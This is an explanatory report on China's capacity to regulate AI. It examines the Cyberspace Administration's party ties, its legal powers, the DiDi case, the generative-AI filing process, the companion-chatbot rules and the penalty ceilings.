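# Can China's Cyberspace Administration and Ministry of Science and Technology oversee AI?

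## Who oversees AI in China, and what does it take to do it?

China has no single agency for artificial intelligence. Outside observers often name two leading bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and public-facing AI services, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) sets research policy. Their ability to oversee AI became a practical question in May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and China announced an official dialogue with the United States on AI.

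A critic argued in 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, and that an international agreement would require still more of them. The criticism came from an exercise that tested a proposed treaty on advanced AI against the realities of Chinese politics. In a one-party state, the critic argued, no one protects a regulator when the central leadership, a provincial government or a well-connected company wants to bend a rule. The critic also thought that a Chinese regulator could be competent and open to inspection without being independent, so the criticism does not rule out effective oversight. Independence, power and incentives need to be assessed separately, because a new statute could give the regulators more power without making them more independent or changing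 their incentives.

### The party above the state

The Communist Party stands above the Chinese government and leaves administration to it. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes parallel party and government hierarchies that extend down to small towns. At each level the party leader outranks the government counterpart, so a provincial party secretary outranks the governor. The seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee are at the top of the system and also hold the chief posts in other institutions. The party's second-ranking official is premier and runs the State Council, the central government cabinet, which has 21 ministries and three ministerial-level commissions. The party's third-ranking official heads the National People's Congress, the legislature. The armed forces formally serve the party rather than the country.

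The division between party and government used to be somewhat clearer. The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) moved a good deal of authority from the State Council to party bodies. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, later revised the State Council's founding statute, the *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (2024). Article 3, which NPC Observer's *NPC 2024* (2024) marks as new, requires the State Council to uphold the party's leadership. Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of the Central Party School's newspaper, told the South China Morning Post in *'Two sessions' 2024* (2024) that four decades of divided work between party and government had ended.

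Much of this control runs through party commissions, bodies of senior leaders under the party's Central Committee that set policy across ministries. Each commission has an office that handles its daily work. The CAC is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and also acts under a state name, an arrangement known in China as "one institution, two nameplates". MOST has been the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission since a reorganisation in 2023. The commissions rarely draft rules themselves. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's guide to the bureaucracy written after the May 2026 summit, says the commissions give political direction and approval, while nearly all of China's AI regulations come from the ministries, the CAC and the state planning commission.

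The CAC, the planning commission and the ministries all hold ministerial rank, so none of them can settle a dispute by outranking the others. Some still have more influence than others. Sheehan places the CAC and the planning commission slightly above their peers because their importance in AI has grown. An agency can also bring a problem to top leaders quickly if a Standing Committee member chairs its commission.

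Central leaders often let provinces and cities try out a policy before adopting it nationally, as Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, explained in *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the organisation's research. Concordia AI had found six provincial-level jurisdictions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. Those policies contained some provisions on ethics and safety testing, but they aimed mainly to promote development. So when a central regulator relies on local officials to supervise an AI company, those officials work for governments that also want the company to grow.

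### What binds and what merely guides

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the country's legal instruments. The constitution comes first, followed by laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. Next come the State Council's administrative regulations, and then departmental rules, which are binding rules that ministry-level bodies issue. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Data Security Law of 2021 rank as laws. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI are departmental rules.

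Because departmental rules rank low, they may only carry out a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, a ministry may not add to the duties of citizens or companies or enlarge its own powers (Article 91). Only laws can define crimes and set their punishments (Article 11), so the CAC could not make it a crime to train a dangerous model. The State Council may also amend or annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate. On paper, then, a Chinese ministry gets its power from the legislature and the State Council. That power can be extended quickly, because a State Council decision is enough to support a new rule on matters that the Legislation Law does not reserve for the legislature.

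Rules from different departments have equal force, and the State Council decides which applies when they conflict. When a subject falls under several departments, either the State Council must regulate it or the departments must write a joint rule. AI falls under several, which helps explain why so many departments sign Chinese AI regulations. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs the CAC's AI rules, and since mid-2023 the planning commission has been listed second among the signatories of the key ones.

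Technical standards are not part of this hierarchy and are often not binding on their own, but a binding procedure can give them force. Providers of generative AI services must register with the CAC and assess the safety of their own services, a procedure known as filing. At the time of Ng's talk, that self-assessment largely followed a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, so a company that ignored the document put its filing at risk.

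So far, the most serious risks appear mainly in documents at this lower level. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024, lists dangers including loss of human control, and Sheehan describes its second version as a roadmap for new batches of standards. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, records a third version in its September 2026 entries. A comprehensive national AI law would give such concerns a stronger legal basis. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, but a senior official of the legislature later signalled a preference for existing regulations and local trials. In October 2026, Concordia AI was still covering drafts by outside experts.

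### The five parts of institutional capacity

Institutional capacity is what a body needs to make others follow a rule. It has five parts. Independence is the freedom to apply the rule when someone powerful objects. Legal power is the authority to demand information, refuse permission and punish. Resources are staff and money, and expertise is the ability to judge the system being inspected. Incentives are what officials stand to gain or lose by enforcing the rule, in their careers and their agency's standing.

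A body can be strong in one part of oversight and weak in another, so the number of laws is a poor measure of it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union, and recorded legal force separately from resources and implementation. It did so because a binding rule and a detailed voluntary framework may address the same conduct yet create different duties, and because mandates and budgets determine whether an agency can carry out either. The framework covers only what policies provide on paper, so judging the CAC or MOST also requires looking at what they do in practice.

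Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI...* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. According to the paper, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others voluntarily let it examine their models, but it cannot license a model or stop its release. Its independence is also doubtful. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

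A regulator is independent from politicians if a minister or party secretary cannot order it to open or drop a case. It is independent from industry if the companies it supervises cannot bend its decisions in their favour, whether directly or through friends in government. A regulator can have one kind of independence without the other. The CAC answers directly to the party leadership, but it overpowered the ride-hailing company DiDi, one of the country's best-known technology firms. Asia Society's *Technology* (2023) recounts that in mid-2021 the CAC investigated DiDi's share listing in New York, declared after the fact that the listing had needed a cybersecurity review, blocked the app and suspended new registrations, and that DiDi eventually delisted.

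Still, the CAC's independence from industry may be limited by its lack of independence from the party leadership, because industry may get from the leadership what it cannot get from the regulator. Sheehan reports that after the debut of ChatGPT, alarm at the American lead prompted China's leaders to reconsider the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them. A regulator under party command has to follow such a change. For a treaty, this suggests that the CAC could strictly enforce a limit on companies if the leadership supports it, but could not stop the leadership from breaking that limit itself.

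### The agencies and their shares

The table combines the maps that Sheehan and Asia Society drew in 2026 with the Congressional Research Service's description of the party's oversight of the police and intelligence services.

| Body | Senior political link | Main part in AI |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, under Cai Qi | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; runs registration and testing before release |
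| MOST | Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang | Advises leaders on science; plans research and funds major projects |
| MIIT | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Industrial policy and technical standards; oversees testing institutes |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission | Ding Xuexiang formally; He Lifeng, vice premier, through personal ties | Coordinates AI policy; plans computing infrastructure; leads the "AI+" programme to spread AI through the economy |
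| Ministry of Public Security | Commission for Political and Legal Affairs | Policing, cybercrime and the security of company networks |
| Ministry of State Security | Commission for Political and Legal Affairs | Intelligence; tests connected with cyber vulnerabilities |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Central Foreign Affairs Commission | AI diplomacy, which its arms control department coordinates |
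| Ministry of Commerce | He Lifeng, who leads trade talks with the United States | Export controls and trade measures |
| People's Liberation Army | Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping | Military uses; tracks commercial breakthroughs |

Asia Society regards the overlap as deliberate. Agencies check one another, and since 2022 Xi has balanced senior leaders' portfolios instead of placing all of AI under one chain of command. Within the party, the CAC reports to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and MOST reports to Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier. These two party chains meet only in the Standing Committee. Asia Society also found no Chinese body that both specialises in the risks of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability) and has authority across the fields those risks affect.

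Among these bodies, the planning commission has the least clear role. The top leadership apparently asked it informally to coordinate the others. Beijing never made the assignment public, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how effective it is. The commission's public role nevertheless appears to be growing. In November 2026 one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, spoke for China at a briefing on the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an international body that Beijing is setting up, and said it had 38 founding members (China Radio International, *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit*, 2026). A diplomat might have been expected to give that briefing, though a single press appearance is weak evidence of a larger role.

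The phrase "two leading bodies" fits the CAC well. It has led most of the binding regulation, and Asia Society was already calling it a "super-regulator" in 2023. For MOST, the phrase describes an earlier period. The ministry was probably the main author of the 2017 national AI development plan, and it led the early push for mandatory ethics review, in which a committee examines a research project before it proceeds. But MIIT took the lead when the government turned ethics review for fields such as AI into a final regulation in 2025. In August 2026, an MIIT vice minister, Xin Guobin, told reporters about ethics review work in several cities, on the same day his ministry put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200, as Xinhua reported in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

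MOST's visibility abroad may be why the older view has persisted. China sent a MOST vice minister to the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in 2023, and the official Chinese account of the 2024 talks with the United States listed MOST second, after the foreign ministry and ahead of the CAC.

The label is defensible if "leading" refers to influence rather than regulation. MOST advises the top leadership on where AI is heading, and people there compare it to the White House's science office. In that role, it could affect whether China accepts an international limit on AI. Other agencies would enforce the limit, and on present evidence the CAC's most important partners in doing so would be the NDRC and MIIT.

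## Is the Cyberspace Administration of China independent?

The CAC is a party body, and its leaders say so openly. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article for the party journal *Qiushi*, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen (2026) described the party's overall leadership of cyberspace work as the essential feature of China's way of governing the internet. He also repeated Xi's warning that the party cannot stay in power for long unless it passes the test of the internet. A regulator with that mission will not defy the party's leaders. It might still be independent of the companies it supervises and of rival ministries, and the law might limit what it does to them.

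### From propaganda office to party institution

The CAC began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, which the State Council's General Office created inside the government's existing information office. According to Jamie Horsley's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a legal analysis for Stanford University's DigiChina project, this parent office was the party's External Propaganda Office under a government name. The new office was responsible for coordinating several agencies' efforts to clean up the internet, managing online news and government propaganda, and punishing websites that broke the rules. Its first director also ran the parent office under both its names and was a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, the party organ in charge of media and ideology.

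In February 2014 a new party "leading group" on cybersecurity and the digital economy held its first meeting. Leading groups are committees of senior officials that coordinate policy across ministries. Xi chaired this one, with the premier, Li Keqiang, and the party's propaganda chief, Liu Yunshan, as his deputies. The party merged the internet office with the group's office under a single official. That August the State Council authorised the reorganised body to manage online content and enforce the rules on it. Its Chinese name stayed the same, but its official English name became the Cyberspace Administration of China.

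Xi's chairmanship did not make the CAC strong at once. DigiChina's *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, written in March 2018, reports that the leading group met irregularly and its office consistently lacked resources. MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security protected their own authority over internet policy, and their rivalry with the CAC delayed the rules needed to carry out the Cybersecurity Law. A December 2017 report for the National People's Congress on how the law was working severely criticised the CAC.

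The party responded in March 2018 by turning the leading group into a permanent commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CAC also took over an MIIT technical centre that develops tools for the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. MIIT kept responsibility for telecommunications networks. DigiChina expected the CAC to gain staff, money and authority over the ministries, but noted that their mandates would still overlap.

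In a notice of 22 March 2018, the State Council then clarified that the CAC belonged among the institutions directly under the party's Central Committee. It listed its own component bodies with bullets but mentioned the CAC without one, describing it as one institution with two nameplates. Later laws likewise refer to the CAC and "State Council departments", never to the CAC and *other* State Council departments. Horsley infers that the CAC is not formally an administrative agency, even when it uses powers that the legislature or the State Council gave it.

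The organisation uses whichever name suits the task. Under the party name it issues party documents, and under the state name it makes rules, fines companies and meets foreign governments. Its website banner used to alternate between the hammer and sickle and the State Council's logo. The legal question is whether the state body ever acts independently of the party body. Outsiders can hardly tell, because the two bodies share a director and an address, and presumably the rest of their staff.

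### Who leads it

Zhuang became director in August 2018 and still held the post in December 2026. Official reports list his titles in the same order: deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, director of the party office, director of the CAC. His predecessors had similar backgrounds. Lu Wei, the first head under the CAC name, was also a deputy head of the propaganda department, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s powerful internet tsar steps aside*. Xu Lin, who replaced him in June 2016, had been Shanghai's propaganda chief, as Hong Kong Free Press (2016) reported. In 2018 DigiChina suggested that a successor to Xu with a technical or security background would signal a shift towards cybersecurity, but the party chose Zhuang, another official with a senior propaganda post.

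The State Council still formally appoints officials to the CAC, although the CAC is outside the government's own structure. On 20 September 2026, the State Council made Zhang Yongjun a deputy director of the CAC in place of Niu Yibing, as Xinhua reported in *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). Horsley had found that, for the CAC's leaders in 2022, news of the party post always came before the State Council's appointment.

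At a staff meeting chaired by Zhang on 5 November 2026, Zhuang told officials to apply the party centre's decisions in every part of their work. According to the commission's office (中央网信办, 2026), the meeting also included an official from the discipline team that the party's anti-corruption body stations in the propaganda department. This suggests that the team polices the CAC as well.

Sources disagree about who chairs the commission above the CAC. Xi was chair in 2018, and the US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021) still named him. In March 2024 the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* cited three unnamed officials who said Xi had given the job to Cai Qi. One of them dated the change to the first half of 2023. The party had not announced the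 change. The only public hint was a cybersecurity meeting in July 2023, where Cai was the most senior official present and read out a directive from Xi.

Zheng repeated the claim later in 2024 in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, but in the same newspaper, so this is not independent confirmation. Asia Society's 2026 map of the AI bureaucracy also puts the commission under Cai. Cai is very probably the chair in December 2026, though the public evidence is press reporting and outside analysis.

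Whether Xi or Cai holds the chair makes little difference to the CAC's independence. The newspaper's sources said that Cai answers to Xi and keeps him informed of the commission's decisions. Xi has also stayed directly involved in the subject. He presided over a Politburo study session on cyberspace governance in November 2025, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Cai's other duties may matter more for AI. One official called him the natural choice because he already oversaw propaganda and the commission mostly spreads the party's messages online. If that is accurate, the commission has to divide its attention between the risks of advanced AI and the much older task of spreading those messages.

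The commission is harder to observe than the CAC. As of August 2022, Horsley could not find a public report of any of its meetings. The party has since adopted regulations for its central decision-making and coordinating bodies. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations*, these probably cover the cyberspace commission, but this is uncertain because the party has never published a list of such bodies.

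Provinces copy the national arrangement. Henan's official newspaper reported that the provincial party secretary chaired a meeting of the province's cyberspace commission in September 2026, with the governor as his deputy (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *省委网络安全和信息化委员会会议召开*). The provincial cyberspace office, the police and the industry department all reported to the meeting. A local branch of the CAC thus has a powerful local patron whose priorities may differ from those of headquarters.

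### An administrative agency in some respects

Horsley compared the CAC with what Chinese law expects of an ordinary administrative agency. The table gives her findings as of August 2022.

| Function | What the CAC did | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Issued departmental rules, usually after a 30-day public comment period | Published rule-making procedures and a yearly agenda |
| Licensing | Published the requirements for press cards and online news licences | General rules on how to contest a licensing decision |
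| Punishment | Had procedures for hearings and appeals in cases about online content | Equivalent rules for its other fields |
| Organisation | Named its director and four deputies | A published structure with duties and staffing |
| Information | Posted selected documents and speeches | An annual disclosure report and a channel for requests |
| Money | Published no figures | A public budget and annual accounts |
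| Complaints | Accepted complaints about party discipline and letters to the director | A clear route to formal review or a court |

The CAC's party status does not fully explain these gaps. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection is also the state name of a party body, and it publishes annual information reports. At least one local branch of the CAC has published them too, and many party organisations publish their budgets. After the 2018 reorganisation, the State Council advised the propaganda department that merged bodies should, in principle, count as administrative organs when they perform legal functions in their own name. On that view, the CAC owed the public the same reports as a ministry. It published none, even though Niu Yibing, then one of its deputy directors, sat on the national leading group for open government.

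In 2018 the Supreme People's Court held that information produced by party organisations is generally party business and exempt from disclosure. The CAC can act as either a party or a state body, so it can usually keep a sensitive document from disclosure by producing it as a party body. It also publishes no staffing figures or accounts, so outsiders cannot work out how many people it assigns to AI or what it spends on them. A foreign government that wanted to know whether China could enforce an agreement would face the same difficulty.

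Horsley also questioned whether the CAC's rules are departmental rules at all. Chinese statutes normally refer to "laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules", but the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 refers to laws, administrative regulations and CAC provisions, as if CAC provisions were not departmental rules. She thought they might eventually become a separate category of legislation. The question has become less pressing since the 2023 revision of the Legislation Law, because the revised law allows "institutions specified by law" to issue departmental rules alongside the ministries, and the CAC fits that description.

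Two court cases involving local CAC branches show how unclear the right to sue the agency remains. In 2019, a court in Harbin ruled that the city's internet information office was not an administrative organ and that citizens could not sue it. In 2020, a plaintiff in Shanghai challenged the local office's reply to an information request and lost because the law did not require disclosure of the information. The Shanghai office apparently never argued that it was immune from suit. Horsley found no lawsuit against the central CAC, so no one knows whether a court would accept one.

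The law makes some of the CAC's decisions final, including the results of its data security reviews. A company that disagrees with the CAC's assessment of its data exports may ask the CAC for a reassessment, but the result of that is also final.

### What has changed since 2022

The CAC's procedures for punishing violations have improved the most. New rules on enforcement procedure took effect in June 2023, replacing 2017 rules that covered only online content. The new rules also cover data security and personal information, apply to both the central CAC and its local branches, and reflect the 2021 overhaul of the Administrative Punishment Law. Horsley had criticised the CAC's old procedures for being too narrow and the CAC for not updating them after the overhaul.

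In August 2025 the CAC added benchmarks to guide officials' discretion over penalties. They sort penalties into grades (none, lighter, ordinary and heavier) so that officials in different places treat similar violations alike. This should make it harder for a local official to punish one company severely and excuse another for the same conduct.

Both documents mainly help headquarters control its branches. The CAC wrote them and can rewrite them, and neither requires it to publish its budget or internal structure. They also cannot settle whether the central CAC can be a defendant, because under the Legislation Law only laws passed by the legislature can govern the litigation system. Zhuang's 2026 article gives little reason to expect that to change. He wants new legislation against online abuse, revised rules for internet services and tougher joint enforcement with other departments, but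 he does not mention appeals against the CAC or disclosure of its decisions.

### The DiDi case

DiDi raised $4.4 billion by listing its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. The CAC may have asked it to wait until after a cybersecurity review. Two days after the listing, the CAC opened such a review, its first, citing unspecified risks to data and national security. It barred DiDi from registering new users during the review. Soon afterwards it ordered app stores to remove the company's apps for illegally collecting personal information.

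The legal basis for the review was weak. Chinese law did not then require government approval for this kind of share sale. The review rules in force covered companies buying or installing products and services that might endanger cybersecurity, and selling shares in New York did not obviously involve either. Horsley also doubted that the CAC had clear authority to stop new registrations or order the apps' removal.

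On 10 July, eight days after opening the review, the CAC published a draft revision of its rules. The draft required a review before certain companies with personal data on more than a million people could list abroad. The CAC had therefore begun to use the power before proposing it. The Cybersecurity Law assigns such rules to several departments jointly, and the CAC had written the original version with others. But according to Horsley, it issued the draft revision and approved the final text alone.

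The review lasted more than a year. The rules in force when it began generally allowed 45 days, or up to three and a half months in contested cases, and even the revised rules allowed only five months. In July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi about US$1.2 billion for violating the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Two of those laws had taken effect only after the review began, so they could apply only to DiDi's later conduct. By the time of the fine, DiDi had lost half its market value.

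An unnamed CAC official gave journalists a long list of DiDi's offences but did not explain what had prompted the review. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The revised Administrative Punishment Law requires agencies to publish penalty decisions that have social impact, and this decision probably had as much impact as almost any in China that year. Without the text, other companies could not learn which practices had led to such a large fine or how the CAC had calculated it.

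The CAC explained even less about its reviews of two other companies, which began shortly after DiDi's. It announced no result, and the companies issued short statements saying they had corrected unspecified security problems.

The case leaves little doubt that the CAC has power over companies, but it is poor evidence that the CAC will confront any company on its own judgement, because the CAC was acting in line with the leadership's existing policy. Chinese regulators had been cracking down on technology companies since November 2020, when they halted the share sale of the financial firm Ant Group, and DiDi was already under scrutiny over competition, labour and privacy. Recent party policy had also called for closer control of data leaving the country.

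The evidence on legal constraint is much less favourable to the CAC. It stretched its jurisdiction, exceeded its deadlines and kept its reasons secret, and no court or legislature publicly called it to account. It evidently cared about having a legal basis, since it revised the rules and eventually named the laws DiDi had broken, but it supplied the basis for the review after deciding to act. A regulator that works this way can respond quickly to a danger its rules don't cover, which could be useful with AI, but it also gives companies less reason to believe that obeying the written rules will keep them safe.

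### Strength from above

The CAC's closeness to the top leadership can be seen as a strength or a weakness. On the favourable view, party backing gives the CAC an authority that an ordinary ministry lacks. A company that wants to escape a CAC order needs the support of someone more senior than Cai Qi, and very few people are. Party backing also helps the CAC against other ministries, as it did in 2018, when MIIT lost its technical centre. Laws passed since 2016 also put the CAC in charge of coordinating the other departments that deal with cybersecurity and personal data.

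This argument has limits, because ministries obstructed the CAC even when it served a group that Xi himself chaired, from 2014 to 2018. The backing of top leaders seems to help most when they have taken a position on the issue. In routine work the CAC still has to negotiate with departments of equal rank. The party created the leading group in 2014 to improve coordination among departments, but in 2026 Zhuang acknowledged that many serious online problems involve several departments and called for them to coordinate better.

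On the unfavourable view, the CAC depends so heavily on the leadership that it cannot refuse it anything. The rules on cybersecurity reviews give the party commission the leading role and final approval, so the CAC cannot finish a review like DiDi's over the commission's objection. Its directors also have no job security. The party expelled one of them, Lu Wei, after a discipline inspection. His expulsion is not evidence that he had resisted anyone, but his successors know they could be removed too. Leaders can also bypass the CAC. When Xi wanted an agreement with the United States in 2015 on the theft of trade secrets by hacking, he sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, and left Lu out.

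Secrecy makes this dependence worse. When an agency publishes its decisions and reasons, it discourages political interference, because outsiders can see when it drops a case or treats two companies differently. The CAC lacks this protection. If a senior leader told it to end an investigation of an AI developer, the public record might look the same as it did for the two reviews that followed DiDi's, with a brief statement from the company and nothing from the regulator.

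Both judgements are sound because they concern different opponents. The CAC can call on the leadership for help against a company, and probably against a province, provided the leadership cares about the outcome, but it has nobody to call on against the leadership itself. The DiDi case does not show how the CAC behaves when it wants to restrain a company that the leadership wants to succeed. DiDi was not such a company in 2021, but several of China's AI developers are now.

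## What powers does the Cyberspace Administration have over AI?

The CAC mainly has power over AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public. It can require tests before a launch, demand an explanation of how a model works, order changes and pull a product from the market. It has much less power over models that companies only use internally. This is because the CAC regulated news sites and social media before AI, and its AI rules reuse the same definitions and procedures.

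### The binding rules

China's system for regulating AI began with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and had largely taken shape by 2026, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The system's rules implement the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

| Instrument | In force | Legal basis | Issued by the CAC with |
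|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | The three statutes and the State Council's measures on internet services | MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, market regulator |
| Provisions on deep synthesis (synthetic media) | 10 January 2023 | The same | MIIT, Ministry of Public Security |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | The three statutes and the Law on Progress of Science and Technology | NDRC, MOST, MIIT, Ministry of Education, Ministry of Public Security, broadcasting regulator |
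| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | The Cybersecurity Law and the three instruments above | MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, broadcasting regulator |
| Interim measures on human-like interactive services (AI companions) | 15 July 2026 | The cybersecurity and data statutes | Four other agencies |

The algorithm provisions cover news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and systems that dispatch drivers. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use shoppers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The provisions also created the algorithm registry that the later AI rules depend on. The deep synthesis provisions, which govern technologies such as cloned voices and virtual presenters, extended the registry to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service.

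Only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" have to enter the registry. The CAC already used this category in 2018, in provisions on security assessments for forums, blogs, chat rooms and public accounts. According to the American law firm MoFo, all the AI-specific regulations require such services to undergo the security assessment in the 2018 provisions. Both requirements therefore depend on a service's possible influence on the public. A modest chatbot that anyone can use easily meets the test, while a far more capable model that a company reserves for its own engineers does not, even if that model could help someone build a weapon.

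The labelling measures require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry both a mark that people can see or hear and a mark in the file's metadata that software can read. The CAC issued the measures under an official notice rather than as a numbered ministerial order, so they rank a step below a departmental rule. Their force comes from the earlier rules they cite and from a mandatory national standard that took effect on the same day.

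*Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) examines the CAC's new measures on companion services, which are chatbots that simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Most CAC rules forbid kinds of content, but Article 8 of the measures also forbids a pattern of behaviour, namely pandering to users to the point of emotional dependence. Providers must intervene and call a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger, and must send a reminder to anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break. They may not offer virtual partners to minors. Customer service, study and office tools are exempt if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, though providers must work out for themselves where that begins. The measures give the CAC power over how a system treats people over weeks or months, which nobody can judge from single answers.

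The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security also introduced a cybersecurity labelling scheme in July 2026, which the CAC's news account, 网信中国, announced in *《网络安全标识管理办法》《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》7月起施行！* (2026), but the scheme is not specific to AI. No binding rule deals specifically with AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. MoFo describes the 2026 document on agents from the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT as a policy framework, and TC260's guide to using agents safely gives practical advice. A company that offers an agent to the public must still follow the generative AI measures if the agent generates content for its users.

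### Launching a chatbot

If a company in Hangzhou trains its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot, it must first complete a filing with the CAC. The process is easier if the company only connects an app to a model that another company has already filed, because it then registers the app with the local cyberspace office.

The company starts by testing its own product. In February 2024 TC260 published requirements for training data, the model and security measures, along with instructions for the assessment. A national standard replaced them in November 2025. Most of the test concerns prohibited content. The company then prepares its application, which normally contains a form, the self-assessment report, the user agreement, its instructions for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the bank of test questions.

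The company submits its application papers to the cyberspace office of its home province, Zhejiang. Officials there check the papers and try out the model, usually through an account the company provides. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the central CAC, which arranges its own review and tests and makes the decision. The developer, the province and the central CAC therefore each test the model, but they all work from much the same requirements.

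The generative AI measures set no deadline for any of this. Compliance advisers in China commonly tell clients to expect several months, because officials can ask for changes and repeat the tests. The chatbot also needs an entry in the older algorithm registry, where the CAC has a time limit of 30 working days after it receives complete papers.

The measures also have no provisions on refusing an application. In practice, officials tell the company what to fix, and the company amends its application or its model and reapplies. It can't safely launch in the meantime. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public AI services that have not completed the filing, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content.

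Calling the requirement a "filing" rather than a licence has legal consequences. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new licence through a departmental rule. Only a law, a State Council regulation or decision, or in some matters a local regulation can. An agency that issues licences must also decide within a fixed period, normally 20 working days, and give reasons when it refuses. A filing, on its face, only tells the government that a service exists, so these protections do not clearly apply. The CAC has in effect built a system of prior approval without the legal basis that a licence would need. Companies have tolerated this, but it leaves a rejected applicant with little legal protection, and the doubts about suing the CAC weaken the applicant's position further.

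Once the filing is complete, the CAC lists the chatbot in its public notices. The latest, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports a total of 1,245 filed generative AI services by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications or functions that call a filed model had registered locally. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 local registrations at the end of 2025. The CAC therefore accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

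The 133 services that completed the filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on mobile phones and one companion service. Foreign companies also file. A list of related news under 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) shows that Apple's AI service completed a filing in early November to cover tablets and laptops. The totals suggest that filing is no great obstacle to a company willing to meet the content requirements. They are weak evidence of how strict the CAC is, because its notices list only successful applicants and don't report how many failed or gave up.

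After the launch, the company must show the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's information page. It must also label the chatbot's output. If a user asks for a version without a visible label, the company must make clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it and keep a record for at least six months. When the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop the output, remove the content, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report to the authorities. It also has to handle complaints and update its entry in the algorithm registry when the registered details change.

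Officials may inspect a generative AI service at any time. Article 19 of the generative AI measures requires the provider to explain the source, amount and types of its training data, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works, and to give inspectors technical help. This is the CAC's broadest power to examine a model. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

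If the company later adds a virtual friend to its chatbot, the companion measures also apply. The company must then carry out a separate security assessment covering eight areas when the feature launches, when the technology changes significantly, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These user thresholds again fit the CAC's concern with influence on the public.

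### Penalties

The generative AI measures rely on the penalties in the three statutes and the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, and set no fines of their own. If none of those laws covers the violation, officials may issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They may suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Under the companion measures, regulators can also summon a provider's legal representative to account for the company's conduct.

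| Legal instrument | Highest fine on a company |
|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | 100,000 yuan |
| Companion measures | 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | 10 million yuan |
| Data Security Law | 10 million yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

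The legislature raised the fines in the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A company that fails to stop the spread of prohibited information now risks a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) if the consequences are especially serious, up from a maximum of 500,000 yuan. The same limit applies to network security failures with especially serious results, such as the loss of a critical system's main functions. The managers responsible can face fines of up to one million yuan. In serious content cases the authorities can also suspend the business, close a website or app, and revoke permits.

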